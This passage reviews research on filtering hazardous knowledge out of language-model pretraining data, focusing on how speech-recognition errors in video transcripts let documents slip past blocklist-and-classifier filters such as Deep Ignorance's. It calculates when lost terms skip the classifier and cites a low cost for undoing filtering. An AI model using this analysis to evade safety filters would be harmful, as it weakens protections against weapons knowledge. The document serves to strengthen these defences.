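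A separate language model can also help by choosing among the recognizer's candidate sentences, though the gains have been modest. It lowered WER from 13.9 to 13.4 percent for Soltau and colleagues' best model, and from 12.3 to 11.1 percent for Li and colleagues on spoken search queries. A language model favors likely wording, so it could also replace a correct but rare term with a common one. Recognizers with a built-in large language model seem less prone to this error, since *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* reports that they handle names and terms noticeably better than older designs.

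### Bulk transcription without these aids

The pipelines that make training text for language models don't appear to use most of these methods. Kandpal and colleagues describe no term lists, slides or correction step for the Common Pile's transcripts. Zellers and colleagues did have a language model tidy YouTube's captions, but they were training a video model. (Developers can also rewrite transcripts to make them better training text, which is a different aim from recovering the words that the speaker used.)

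Pipelines that produce data for speech software correct transcripts more thoroughly. According to Zolkepli, the pipeline for NVIDIA's Granary, a speech collection in 25 languages, runs recognition twice, filters out invented text and restores punctuation. So some correction is practical at scale, and language model developers could copy the method.

Bulk transcription may lack protections that the standard Whisper software includes. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, doesn't offer Whisper's compression check for loops of repeated text. In *Stan*, one lecture transcribed without measures against loops contained four such loops.

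A faster model can produce more false repeats without scoring worse on a leaderboard. Whisper's turbo version is about twice as fast as large-v3 on long recordings and has a lower word error rate on them (11.0 percent against 11.2). But when Zolkepli tested both on speech that repeated a word or phrase a known number of times, turbo wrote at least 18 times too many repeats in the worst 5 percent of clips. At the same cutoff, large-v3 wrote the correct number.

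Almost every video has a title, and often a description, in which the uploader has usually spelled the main terms correctly. This text is easy to keep with the transcript. With the title "Sourdough for beginners", for example, the subject is still clear even if the recognizer wrote "van" for every "levain".

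## Experiments on harmful-content classifiers that read transcripts

When a recognizer writes "van" for "levain", a classifier may still identify the sourdough lesson from the other words. The best way to test this is to run the same classifier on the recognizer's output and on a correct transcript of the same speech. Researchers have done this for toxic speech, such as insults, slurs and threats. Toxic speech is a different target from hazardous knowledge, but these experiments come closest to measuring how much accuracy a filter loses when it works from automatic transcripts.

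### The same clips with corrected transcripts

*On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) reports the central experiment. It used 1,954 short English and Spanish clips from MuTox, a collection of speech labeled for toxicity that includes a Whisper transcript of each clip. Three annotators per language listened to the clips and decided whether each one was toxic and whether it mentioned a social group, such as women or Muslims. They saw the transcripts only after making these decisions, and corrected the 21 percent that did not match the audio.

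The team then ran three text classifiers on both versions:

- ETOX is a list of toxic words in 200 languages. It flags a clip if the transcript contains one of them.
- Detoxify is a neural network trained on written comments from Wikipedia and other websites.
- MuTox-ASR is a neural network trained on both speech and text, but in this test it received only the transcript.

Bell and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number:

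$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The sourdough filter with 67 percent precision and 80 percent recall would have an F1 of 0.73. Bell and colleagues report that correcting the transcripts improved F1 only marginally. They show the scores before and after correction in a bar chart but do not print the values.

They also measured the false positive rate, the share of harmless clips that a classifier flags. They were most interested in harmless clips that mention a social group, because toxicity classifiers often mistake a mention for an insult. Correcting the transcripts had little or no effect on this rate.

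Both runs used the same speech, labels and classifiers, so only recognition errors can explain a difference between their results. Any mistake that a classifier still makes on a corrected transcript must have another cause. The words may be ambiguous without the speaker's tone, or the classifier may have learned a misleading pattern from its training data. For example, a sourdough filter that had learned to remove every lesson mentioning rye flour would still do so with a perfect transcript. Bell and colleagues conclude that developers would reduce bias more by improving the classifiers than by improving transcription. They add that this may not hold for languages in which recognizers make more errors.

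### Why the experiment may understate the loss

The transcripts were already very good. English clips in MuTox last 3.8 seconds on average, which is nine or ten words at 150 words a minute. If each faulty transcript had one or two wrong words, the word error rate would be about 2 to 4 percent. Rai and colleagues found a rate roughly three to six times as high for Whisper on technical lectures, so transcripts of lessons may be much harder for a classifier to handle.

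The number of toxic clips with a faulty transcript was also small. One MuTox partition has 973 English and 981 Spanish clips, exactly 1,954 in total, and its original labels mark 357 of them as toxic. If these are the same clips, and if errors were as common in toxic speech as in other speech, only about 75 toxic clips had a transcript to correct. Bell and colleagues describe their work as exploratory and did not test the results for statistical significance.

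A more serious problem is that Costa-jussà, Meglioli and colleagues (2024) picked likely toxic clips for *MuTox* by running Detoxify on existing transcripts. If a recognizer had turned an insult into a harmless word, the clip was less likely to be chosen, so the dataset probably underrepresents the recognition errors that would make a transcript classifier miss toxicity. Costa-jussà and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may favor toxicity visible in text, though they think using several classifiers and thresholds reduced the bias.

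### Classifying the sound directly

The MuTox classifier can also work without a transcript. *Seamless* (2023), a paper on speech translation, introduced the classifier and a dataset of the same name, and Costa-jussà and colleagues later extended both. An encoder turns either speech or text into the same kind of vector, which a small neural network then scores. The team could therefore give the classifier either a recording or its Whisper large-v2 transcript.

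One metric is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic clip scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1. The other metric is recall when precision matches that of the ETOX word list, about 40 percent in these two languages.

| Classifier | Input | AUC, English | AUC, Spanish | Recall, English | Recall, Spanish |
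|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuTox | Sound | 0.63 | 0.65 | 23% | 32% |
| MuTox | Whisper transcript | 0.75 | 0.73 | 67% | 74% |
| Detoxify | Whisper transcript | 0.71 | 0.71 | – | – |
| ETOX word list | Whisper transcript | – | – | 31% | 33% |

With a transcript, the classifier caught two to three times as many toxic clips as it did from the sound, but the average AUC over all the languages was nearly the same (0.80 with transcripts and 0.79 with sound). A developer therefore could not have avoided the problem of transcripts by using this classifier on the sound instead. These results do not show that recognition errors are harmless, because the encoder may represent English and Spanish text better than speech.

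In Bell and colleagues' comparison, the sound-based classifier had the lowest F1 of the four, but its precision was much higher than the transcript-based classifier's. It also wrongly flagged fewer clips that mentioned a social group.

The word list had recall above 80 percent on profanity but did poorly on hate speech and threats of violence, which people can express in ordinary words. It also produced many false alarms for mild insults such as "stupid". A blocklist therefore works best when the target has its own vocabulary and the recognizer spells that vocabulary correctly. Sourdough has its own vocabulary, but the recognizer may misspell "levain".

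### Recognition errors in both directions

Results in *SeamlessM4T* (2023) hint that transcription hides toxic words. The paper measured how often its translation system added toxic terms. It detected them in 0.19 percent of text translations but only 0.13 percent of speech translations, which had to be transcribed before checking. On another test set, the rates were 0.21 and 0.16 percent. The paper hypothesizes that transcribing speech before checking it tends to cause false negatives. If so, transcription may have hidden a quarter to a third of the cases, which would be a substantial loss. The software that generated the speech could also have garbled some of the words.

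Recognizers can also add toxic words that nobody spoke. In *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022) collected about 7,000 videos from 24 children's YouTube channels and compared YouTube's captions with Amazon's transcripts. In one video, "if you like this craft keep on watching" became "if you like this crap". Other errors turned "fluffy" and "duck" into obscenities. The services also produced text for some videos without speech, and some of that text was hateful.

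The choice of recognizer made a large difference. Ramesh and colleagues report counts of highly inappropriate words that total 57 in YouTube's captions and 813 in Amazon's. They call these words potentially invented because they did not check each one against the audio. Both services have probably changed since 2022, but confusion between short, similar-sounding words is not specific to those versions.

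As Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) explain in *Toxicity of the Commons*, the researchers who built C4 removed every document that contained any term from a public list of obscene words. Under that rule, an entire craft lesson for children could be removed because the speech recognizer once misheard "fluffy" as a word on the list.

### What happens when the error rate is higher

Studies of other classification tasks cover much higher error rates. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2024) tested a classifier trained on manual transcripts to identify people with Alzheimer's disease from their speech. It was 88 percent accurate both on manual transcripts and on a recognizer's output with a WER of 33.9 percent.

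Accuracy was the same with both kinds of transcript, but the classifier labeled 8 of the 48 speakers differently. With the recognizer's output, it correctly identified 23 of the 24 patients but wrongly flagged 5 of the 24 other people. It produced more false positives than with manual transcripts, possibly because garbled text resembles the speech of someone who struggles to find words. A hazard filter could likewise keep the same overall accuracy while missing different documents, and the accuracy figure would not show whether the newly missed ones were the most dangerous.

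*Toward Automated Detection of Biased Social Signals* (2024) reports a similar result for clinical conversations. A classifier built on BERT, a language model, scored an average AUC of 0.737 on manual transcripts and 0.763 on automatic ones. The spread around each average is several times larger than this difference, so the result is weak evidence that transcription errors help, but better evidence that they did little damage. Social signals are spread over much of what people say, so a classifier can lose many individual words and still detect them.

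The kind of error also matters. *Impact of ASR on Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2019) added controlled amounts of simulated errors to transcripts. Deleted words reduced the classifier's performance significantly more than inserted or substituted words, which had about the same effect as random noise. The classifier relied on measured features of the speaker's language, so the result may not transfer to a modern neural network. But a deletion removes all the evidence a word carried, while a substitution such as "sour dough" may leave some of it.

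A test on instructional video should therefore report more than WER. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026), a study of question-answering systems that search documents, sorts recognition errors into names, numbers, function words such as "the", and other content words. This method would need changes before it could be used for lessons. It identifies names by their capital letters, so it would count the loss of "levain" as an ordinary content-word error. It identifies numbers by their digits, so it would miss a change from "forty" to "fourteen" if the transcript spelled them out.

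### A parallel from scanned text

Scanned books and newspapers have the same two problems as transcripts, because the software misreads some characters and the style differs from that of a modern web page. Arnett and colleagues ran an existing toxicity classifier, trained on modern web text, on passages from Common Corpus. Some harmless passages got scores close to 1, the maximum:

- A list of dietary laws and tithes from the Bible scored 0.99.
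- A passage in French about inscriptions on church bells, mostly in capitals and with garbled accents, scored 0.97.
- A newspaper page with a baking powder advertisement and a report on the census was also among the high scorers, perhaps because it contained the words "fear, hate and strike" and "army".

The Bible passage is readable and almost free of scanning errors, so its style is the most likely cause of its high score. The French passage is harder to interpret because its capitals, errors and language could each have raised the score. Arnett and colleagues chose these examples from the highest-scoring texts, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

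Noise can thus hide toxic text or make harmless text look toxic. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the noise resembles. Angry people type in capitals, so a classifier trained on web comments may mistake a badly scanned inscription in capitals for an angry comment. Speech recognizers seldom produce whole passages in capitals, but a transcript without punctuation could resemble a careless online comment.

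Arnett and colleagues responded by training Celadon, the classifier that Pleias uses for Common Corpus, on the kind of text it would have to filter:

1. They took two million passages from 13 collections of old books and newspapers. Software had corrected some of the scanning errors, but others remained.
2. They rated a few passages by hand from 0 to 3 in five categories: bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion and disability, plus violence.
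3. They tested three language models as raters, chose Llama 3.1 because its ratings were closest to their own, and had it label all two million passages.
4. They trained a much smaller model on about 641,000 of the labeled passages, after removing many harmless ones so that these would not dominate.

Even then, high ratings were rare. To keep Celadon from rating everything 0, the team adjusted how much each rating counted during training:

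$$w_i = C \times \frac{\log(1+E_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{C}\log(1+E_k)}$$

Here *C* is the number of possible ratings (four), and $E_i$ is the number of mistakes involving rating *i*. The logarithm limits the weight of common ratings, so a rating with 10,000 mistakes gets only about twice the weight of one with 100.

On 133,000 passages held back from training, Celadon's disability rating matched Llama's 98.5 percent of the time. A model that always answered 0 would probably have done almost as well, because 97.9 percent of the training passages were rated 0 in this category. Arnett and colleagues therefore prefer a weighted accuracy that accounts for how rare each rating is, and this was between 70 and 75 percent in all five categories. The test measures agreement with Llama, whose ratings may be wrong.

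Celadon processed 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, while Llama took 205. Developers could train a filter for transcripts in the same way, with the advantage that the large model could label each video from its title and a corrected transcript while the small model learned from the recognizer's uncorrected output. The small model might then learn that a transcript about feeding a "van" with flour and water comes from a sourdough lesson.

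### Informal speech without recognition errors

A classifier trained on written text could also have trouble with a perfect transcript. Speech differs from writing in grammar and register (the style of language suited to a situation), as Bell and colleagues point out, and better speech recognition will not change this. The baker says "tip it out and knock the air out of it, just gently", while a written recipe would use "turn out the dough and deflate it gently".

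To separate register from recognition error, a researcher would need four versions of the same lesson:

| | Without recognition errors | With recognition errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Written style** | The recipe as published | The recipe read aloud and transcribed by a recognizer |
| **Spoken style** | The lesson transcribed by hand | The lesson transcribed by a recognizer |

As an invented example, suppose a filter catches 90 percent of published sourdough recipes, 80 percent of hand-transcribed lessons and 75 percent of machine-transcribed ones. The shift from written to spoken register would then account for 10 points of the 15-point drop, and speech recognition errors for the other 5. A developer who tested only on transcripts could correct those errors, recover 5 points and miss the larger loss.

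Bell and colleagues tested only the bottom row. Their results for Detoxify on corrected transcripts come closest to testing the effect of register, because its developers trained it on written comments. But there is no matching set of written texts for comparison, so the results might reflect register, missing tone of voice, or disagreement about what is toxic. Annotators were initially unanimous on only 66 percent of the clips.

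Another possible way to test whether register hinders toxicity detection is to compare Detoxify with the MuTox classifier, which was trained partly on speech. When both used Whisper transcripts, MuTox had the higher AUC in English (0.75 against 0.71), but across the seven languages that Detoxify supports, the averages were 0.77 for MuTox and 0.76 for Detoxify. One would expect a wider gap if register were a serious obstacle, but the way the clips were selected makes the comparison unreliable. Costa-jussà and colleagues deliberately included clips that Detoxify had scored as toxic, and only 16 percent of all the English clips were in fact toxic. The harmless clips therefore include many that Detoxify had already misclassified, which lowers its score for reasons unrelated to register.

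The clips are also more formal than most how-to videos. The annotators noticed that many came from Bible passages and sermons, which speakers often read aloud or prepare in advance. A clip of 2 to 8 seconds is too short to contain the digressions, false starts and returns to an earlier step that distinguish a spoken lesson from a written one.

*ViToSA* (Do, Huynh and Nguyen, 2025) has since released 11,000 clips of Vietnamese speech with human transcripts and labels for the toxic words. These could be used to repeat the corrected-transcript experiment in Vietnamese, but the top row of the table would still be empty.

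### From insults to technical terms

None of the experiments tested whether these results apply to hazard filters. Speakers usually express toxicity in common words, which recognizers mostly get right, but hazardous knowledge depends more on rare technical terms, which recognizers get wrong several times as often. The small improvement that Bell and colleagues found after correction may therefore understate how much recognition errors weaken a hazard filter.

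Taboo words are short and familiar, so a recognizer can write "crap" for "craft" about as easily as the reverse. Errors involving technical terms mostly replace the term with a more common word. A recognizer may write "van" for "levain", for example, but will hardly ever write "levain" for "van". If this holds for hazardous subjects, recognition errors will cause many more misses than false alarms.

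In a ten-word clip, one mistranscribed word can remove the only sign of an insult, whereas a full lesson gives a classifier many other clues to its subject. A blocklist cannot use those clues, so transcription errors probably reduce its accuracy more on technical transcripts than the toxicity experiments suggest. For a classifier that uses the whole text, the rarer terms in technical lessons make filtering harder and the extra context makes it easier. The toxicity results do not show which effect is larger.

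## How a hazard filter handles spoken text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe the best-documented hazard filter so far. They wanted to keep a language model from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They worked with what they call proxy knowledge, which is published facts about related topics covered by a public test called WMDP-Bio, instead of dangerous material. They did not try the filter on video transcripts, but they published enough of its design to work out how it would handle one.

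### The two stages

The first stage is a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The team had a language model extract specialist terms from 15,231 scientific papers that contain proxy knowledge and then check each term for relevance. They kept only terms concentrated in those papers rather than spread across biology in general. Documents with two or more listed terms go to the second stage. The rest enter the training data without further checks, as did 91.58 percent of the 410 million documents in the main training set.

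The second stage is a classifier, a version of ModernBERT-Large that the team trained on 198,184 labeled documents. It scores chunks of up to 8,192 tokens from 0 to 1, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. The team set the threshold this low because they preferred losing harmless documents to keeping dangerous ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together removed only 0.94 percent of the main training set.

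Suppose a developer builds the same filter for sourdough. The blocklist might include "levain", "banneton" (the basket that holds the rising dough) and "autolyse" (a rest before the baker adds the salt). A ten-minute lesson fits into one chunk, while an hour-long lecture needs two. The filter removes a transcript if any chunk scores high, so an hour of unrelated talk would not dilute the score the way it can with the Common Pile's toxicity classifiers. But if only one of the listed terms appears in the transcript, the classifier never scores it.

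Long transcripts are more likely to match at the first stage because a longer text has more chances to contain two listed terms. Transcripts in the Common Pile average about 4,700 tokens, while documents in the main training set average about 1,200. Some of the extra matches will be accidental.

The team also tested a stricter version that removes every document containing two listed terms, without using the classifier. This version is no better at catching a transcript that has lost its listed terms, because it relies on the same list. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the work, calls a combination of the two versions the most effective. The combination uses the blocklist alone for the first 500 billion tokens of training and adds the classifier only for the last 50 billion. For most of the training data, whether a transcript is removed would therefore depend only on the list.

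### The effect on trained models

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the filtering. They tested proxy knowledge with a multiple-choice test and a cloze test. For the multiple-choice test, they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the cloze test, the model rates each answer separately, without the other options in the prompt. Random guessing scores 25 percent on both.

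| Filter on the first 500 billion tokens | Filter on the last 50 billion | Multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

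All four filters lowered the cloze score to about the level of guessing, with little change in general knowledge. The multiple-choice scores fell by 6 to 9 points but stayed well above 25 percent. After further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filters had removed, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filter would take less than $100 of computing, so the protection depends largely on how hard it is to get suitable text.

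These scores are good evidence that the filter caught most of the relevant text in this corpus, but much weaker evidence about how it handles transcripts, because the listed training sources include no separate collection of video transcripts. They are web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia, a question-and-answer site and sets of instructions and exercises. Some of the web pages may contain transcripts, but the team did not count them.

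The test also favors written sources because its questions are based on scientific papers. If a filtered sourdough model had learned from videos how dough should feel before baking, a test based on fermentation papers might not reveal it.

### The synthetic lectures

O'Brien and colleagues recognized part of this problem. Almost all their expert-labeled documents were scientific papers, and they worried that a classifier trained on these might not work on other kinds of documents, such as lecture transcripts.

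Their main remedy was to have a language model rewrite every target paper as a lecture, an exam and an article. They did the same for a sample of general biology papers, so that the classifier would also train on harmless text in these forms. For the lectures, they instructed the model to use a conversational but scholarly tone, include rhetorical questions and cues for changing slides, and keep all technical terms, numbers and statistical results. Rewriting added 45,801 target documents to the training data, about 15,000 of them lectures.

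These lectures are useful practice for a classifier, but they only partly substitute for real transcripts. The text is clean, with every term spelled correctly, and the model marked important points with asterisks, which a speech recognizer would not normally add. A real baker corrects himself, leaves sentences unfinished and calls the starter "this stuff" while holding up the jar.

The classifier could also learn to treat the language model's writing style as a sign of proxy knowledge, because 71 percent of the rewritten documents in the training data are targets, compared with 21 percent of the original papers. It would then do better on synthetic lectures than on real ones, and it might wrongly remove harmless text written by a language model. The team kept all versions of a paper in the same part of the data so that the classifier could not simply remember a paper from training, but this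 does not remove the clue from style.

### What the recall figures cover

The blocklist caught 98 percent of the target documents in two test sets. Its precision was 58 percent in one and 44 percent in the other, so about half of the documents it flagged were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues do not report recall for lectures alone. They give the classifier's threshold and training settings but not its recall for any form of text.

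We can still calculate a lower limit for the share of lectures the blocklist caught. The first test set appears to contain 9,782 target documents, including the rewritten versions, since the reported accuracy fits that number. About 2,446 of them would be lectures. At a recall of 98.02 percent, the blocklist missed about 194 documents. Even if all 194 were lectures, it would still have caught 92 percent of the lectures. The blocklist therefore works well on clean synthetic lectures, as expected when the prompt preserves the technical terms.

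The second test set adds web pages that a language model had labeled. The team took these pages from the ones the blocklist had already flagged, so the blocklist caught every target among them by definition. This accounts for the slight rise in recall from 98.02 to 98.21 percent. These pages can't be used to measure how many target pages the blocklist missed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure their filters' accuracy on the actual training data, because labeling enough of it would have been very difficult. The 98 percent figure comes from papers and rewritten papers, so it should not be applied to web pages, let alone to the output of a speech recognizer.

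The precision figures also depend on the test sets. Most harmless documents in the first set are about biology, so they are easy to confuse with the targets. In the main training set, the blocklist flagged only 8.42 percent of documents, many of them ordinary articles that mentioned the COVID-19 pandemic.

### When the recognizer loses listed terms

A simple calculation shows how the rule of two terms could fail on transcripts. Suppose a sourdough lesson contains *n* different terms from the blocklist. The recognizer loses each term with probability *e*, meaning that the correct spelling appears nowhere in the transcript. If the losses are independent, the chance that fewer than two terms survive is

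$$P = e^n + n(1-e)e^{n-1}$$

The first part is the chance that the recognizer loses every term, and the second is the chance that it keeps exactly one, which can happen in *n* ways.

If the baker uses only "levain" and "banneton", and *e* is 20 percent, the lesson has a 36 percent chance of skipping the classifier. With five listed terms, the chance falls to 0.7 percent.

| Chance of losing each term | 2 listed terms | 3 listed terms | 5 listed terms | 10 listed terms |
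|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 2.8% | 0.05% | Under 0.001% |
| 20% | 36% | 10% | 0.7% | Under 0.001% |
| 45% | 70% | 43% | 13% | 0.5% |

These figures are illustrative. The 20 and 45 percent rows are close to Whisper's error rates on specialist terms in the two sets of conference talks that Sinhamahapatra and Niehues tested, but those rates count each mention of a term separately. If a speaker uses a term several times, the recognizer may get it right at least once.

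Those extra chances help less if the recognizer repeats its mistakes. Suppose it gets each mention wrong 45 percent of the time, and the baker says each of the two terms three times. If the mistakes are independent, it misses all three mentions of a given term only 9 percent of the time, and the lesson skips the classifier 17 percent of the time. If it transcribes a term the same way at every mention, the extra mentions don't help, and the lesson skips the classifier 70 percent of the time. Recognizers tend to repeat mistakes for the same speaker and word, so the true rate is probably between 17 and 70 percent.

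Errors in different terms can also occur together, for example because the speaker has an unfamiliar accent or a poor microphone. Suppose the recognizer loses 5 percent of terms in four fifths of recordings and 80 percent in the rest. The average loss is still 20 percent, but the results change:

| Listed terms in the lesson | Skips the classifier if losses are independent | Skips it if losses are concentrated in poor recordings |
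|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 27% |
| 3 | 10% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 15% |

With two terms, the concentrated errors help the filter, because it needs both terms to be transcribed correctly, and in most of the clear recordings they now are. With five terms, the filter misses about twenty times as many lessons as the simple formula predicts. Nearly all of these come from the poor recordings, where the extra terms help little because the recognizer gets most of them wrong.

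A term also counts as lost if the recognizer writes it differently from the blocklist, for example "T sixty-five" for T65, a French grade of flour.

The calculation suggests that a lecture full of technical vocabulary would normally reach the classifier, but a short demonstration with few listed terms often might not. The proportion of each kind among hazardous videos is unknown. A developer could estimate *n* by counting listed terms in a sample of corrected transcripts, and *e* by comparing them with the recognizer's output.

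### Filters without a keyword gate

A filter that runs a classifier on every document can check a transcript even if it doesn't contain two correctly spelled terms. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic used a classifier to find information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in pretraining data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. Filtering reduced the models' advantage over random guessing by 33 percent on a test of harmful capabilities.

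In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep models from learning it while preserving related biology. Alec Radford also led the development of Whisper. The paper's classifier labels individual tokens rather than whole documents, so a similar filter for sourdough could remove two minutes on the subject from a general bread lesson and keep the rest.

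The researchers tested two ways of filtering out unwanted tokens. With loss masking, the model still receives the tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never receives them. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, token removal was equivalent to cutting the computing power used to learn medicine by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing whole documents.

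The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, so it can distinguish, for example, a computer virus from a virus in a patient. Context might also make up for some recognition errors, such as "van" for "levain". Rathi and Radford designed their labels to cover whole phrases rather than single keywords, which should help with such errors, but they did not test misrecognized terms.

Their classifier learned mostly from formal writing, a weakness it shares with the ModernBERT one. About 75 percent of its training documents were academic papers and books, and the rest came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. It reached an F1 score of 0.894 on a test set of only FineWeb-Edu pages. Transcripts of chatty how-to videos are unlike most of the text in either source, so this score may overstate how well the classifier works on them.

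Rathi and Radford studied classifier errors by flipping some of the labels at random. The original labels already had an error rate of about 11 percent, and flipping 5 percent of them raises it to about 15 percent. They found that even small increases in the error rate made filtering considerably less effective, but further errors mattered less once there were already many.

This is a reason to take recognition errors seriously, but the experiment's random flips were scattered over the whole corpus. Errors in real transcription are more likely to affect the same speakers and technical terms repeatedly, so a filter could miss an entire lesson while its average error rate barely changed.

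Rathi and Radford could partly compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold. This removes more of the unwanted text but also more harmless text. A sufficiently large model can relearn the harmless subjects from what is left, though its performance still drops somewhat on everything. The method also requires the classifier to score unwanted passages higher than most harmless ones, which nobody has shown for badly transcribed speech.

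| Filter | Depends on correctly spelled terms | Learned mainly from formal writing | Harmless text it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist only | Yes | Yes, since the terms come from papers | Whole documents |
| Blocklist, then classifier | Yes, for a document to reach the classifier | Yes | Whole documents |
| Rathi and Radford's document classifier | Less | Yes | Whole documents |
| Rathi and Radford's token classifier | Less | Yes | Words and passages |

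Another approach, knowledge localization, is designed for labels that miss some of the unwanted text. The developer trains the model to store a subject in a chosen set of weights, then deletes those weights. The model tends to store unlabeled examples there too if they resemble the labeled ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which this still worked when the labels covered only half of the harmful samples. The method could therefore help with missed transcripts, but only if the model processes a garbled spoken lesson much as it processes a labeled paper.

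### Classifying every transcript

Some developers do not yet have a hazard filter to adapt to speech. Reflection removed pornographic material and personal data from the training corpus for its Beam model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it plans to use detection tailored to individual harms on future training data.

For a developer that already has a two-stage filter, the simplest improvement is to skip the blocklist for transcripts and run the classifier on all of them. This would take very little extra computation. O'Brien and colleagues used about 6.9 × 10¹⁹ operations to classify the flagged 8.42 percent of their main training set. If flagged documents are of average length, classifying the whole set would take about 8.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 2.6 percent of the computation they used for training. The YouTube part of the Common Pile is less than a hundredth the size of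 that set, so classifying all its transcripts would take about 0.025 percent of the training computation.

False positives are a bigger problem. The team took the classifier's web training examples from pages that the blocklist had flagged. A transcript with no blocklisted terms is therefore unlike those examples, and a threshold as low as 0.0105 might remove many harmless transcripts. If the filter wrongly removed 1 percent of the Common Pile's transcripts, the corpus would lose about 10,000 lessons. A developer could choose a separate threshold for speech, but would need labeled transcripts to find a good one.

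The results from *Deep Ignorance* suggest that developers can tolerate removing some harmless text. The blocklist alone removed nearly a tenth of the training data with little effect on general knowledge, and EleutherAI concludes that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. Losing harmless videos may still hurt practical skills more than general knowledge, because a filter could remove a large share of the few good explanations of a rare repair.

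A less drastic change would be to send a transcript to the classifier if it contains at least one listed term. In the sourdough example, with two terms and a 20 percent chance of losing each, the share of lessons that skip the classifier would fall from 36 to 4 percent, assuming independent losses. The classifier would have to process more documents, but that is not a serious obstacle for a collection of this size.

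### Training on real recognizer output

Sending more transcripts to the classifier doesn't help if it can't recognize their subject. The most direct remedy is to train it on the output of speech recognizers. Arnett and colleagues did something similar for toxicity when they trained Celadon on scanned text with the errors left in.

Getting the labels is the difficult part. O'Brien and colleagues note that the creators of the WMDP collections spent more than $200,000 on the datasets and tests. Labeling lectures would also require experts, who would first have to watch the videos or correct the transcripts. For a dangerous subject, the developer would then own an expert-labeled collection of the material it wants to suppress, and would have to store it securely.

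Starting from the synthetic lectures would take less work. Software could read them aloud in different voices, add background noise, and run the recordings through the recognizer. The labels would carry over from the original papers. If each of the 15,000 lectures lasted ten minutes, this would produce about 2,500 hours of audio, which Whisper could transcribe in less than 40 processor-hours at its leaderboard speed. The transcripts would contain real recognition errors, but a synthetic voice is usually clearer than a person working in a kitchen, and the sentences would still sound like a lecture written by a language model.

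The developer could use the same recordings to test the existing filter, since O'Brien and colleagues have released their code. The difference in recall between the clean and transcribed lectures would give the missing value of *e* under controlled conditions. The developer would have to repeat at least part of this work after switching recognizers, because a new one makes different mistakes.

Random noise in the labels is less of a problem for a token classifier than for a document classifier. Rathi and Radford had a weak classifier label a set of texts, then trained a stronger one on those labels. The stronger classifier became more accurate than the weak one at token level but not at document level. If this result holds for speech, developers with only rough labels for their transcripts may do better with a token classifier.

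### Matching by sound

A blocklist could also match words that sound like a listed term. The developer would convert the list and the transcript into sequences of speech sounds, then count close matches as well as exact ones. Then "le van" could match "levain", and "sour dough" would match "sourdough" without a separate entry for each spelling.

Short terms would cause many false matches. A filter that treats "van" as a possible "levain" would flag videos about deliveries and camping trips. Long terms are safer because few other phrases share all their sounds. The developer could allow approximate matches only for terms above a certain length, and use those matches only to send a transcript to the classifier, never to remove it directly. If accidental matches sent an extra 1 percent of the Common Pile's transcripts to the classifier, it would process about 10,000 more documents, which would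 take almost no extra compute.

The method needs a pronunciation for every listed term, but speakers don't always pronounce a term the same way. It also fails when the recognizer drops the term. If the developer has kept the recording, it could search the audio or check the recognizer's second- and third-ranked guesses for each passage, which often include the right word. Keeping that information for a million hours of video takes more storage and a more complicated pipeline than saving one plain transcript per video.

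### Titles and channels

A pipeline can recover correct spellings with little compute by putting the title and description at the top of the transcript before filtering. If a sourdough lesson has two listed terms and one is in the title, the lesson would skip the classifier only if the recognizer lost the other. With a 20 percent loss rate, that lowers the chance of skipping from 36 to 20 percent. Requiring only one listed term when it appears in the title would reduce that chance to zero for this lesson.

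Titles are less useful when they are vague, misleading or about something else. "You won't believe this loaf" contains no listed terms, and the title of a two-hour course rarely mentions every topic in it. The classifier would also need training examples with titles, or it might give titles too much weight. Many text collections have separated the transcript from the rest of the page, so a developer who uses one may have to look up each video again, and some videos will no longer be online.

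Channel data can help find lessons whose titles reveal little. If the filter catches several sourdough lessons from one channel, the developer could use a lower threshold for the channel's other videos or have a person review them. This is slower than removing the whole channel, but it keeps a baking school's lessons on white bread. The method works poorly for channels with only a few videos, which are common in YouTube-Commons.

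Each of these defenses has at least one of the problems that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists for filtering at scale: high costs, classification errors and damage to data quality. Most developers could sensibly start by adding titles and classifying every transcript, because both are cheap and neither depends on perfect recognition. Training on recognizer output would take more work, but it addresses informal speech as well as wrong words if the recordings come from real lessons.

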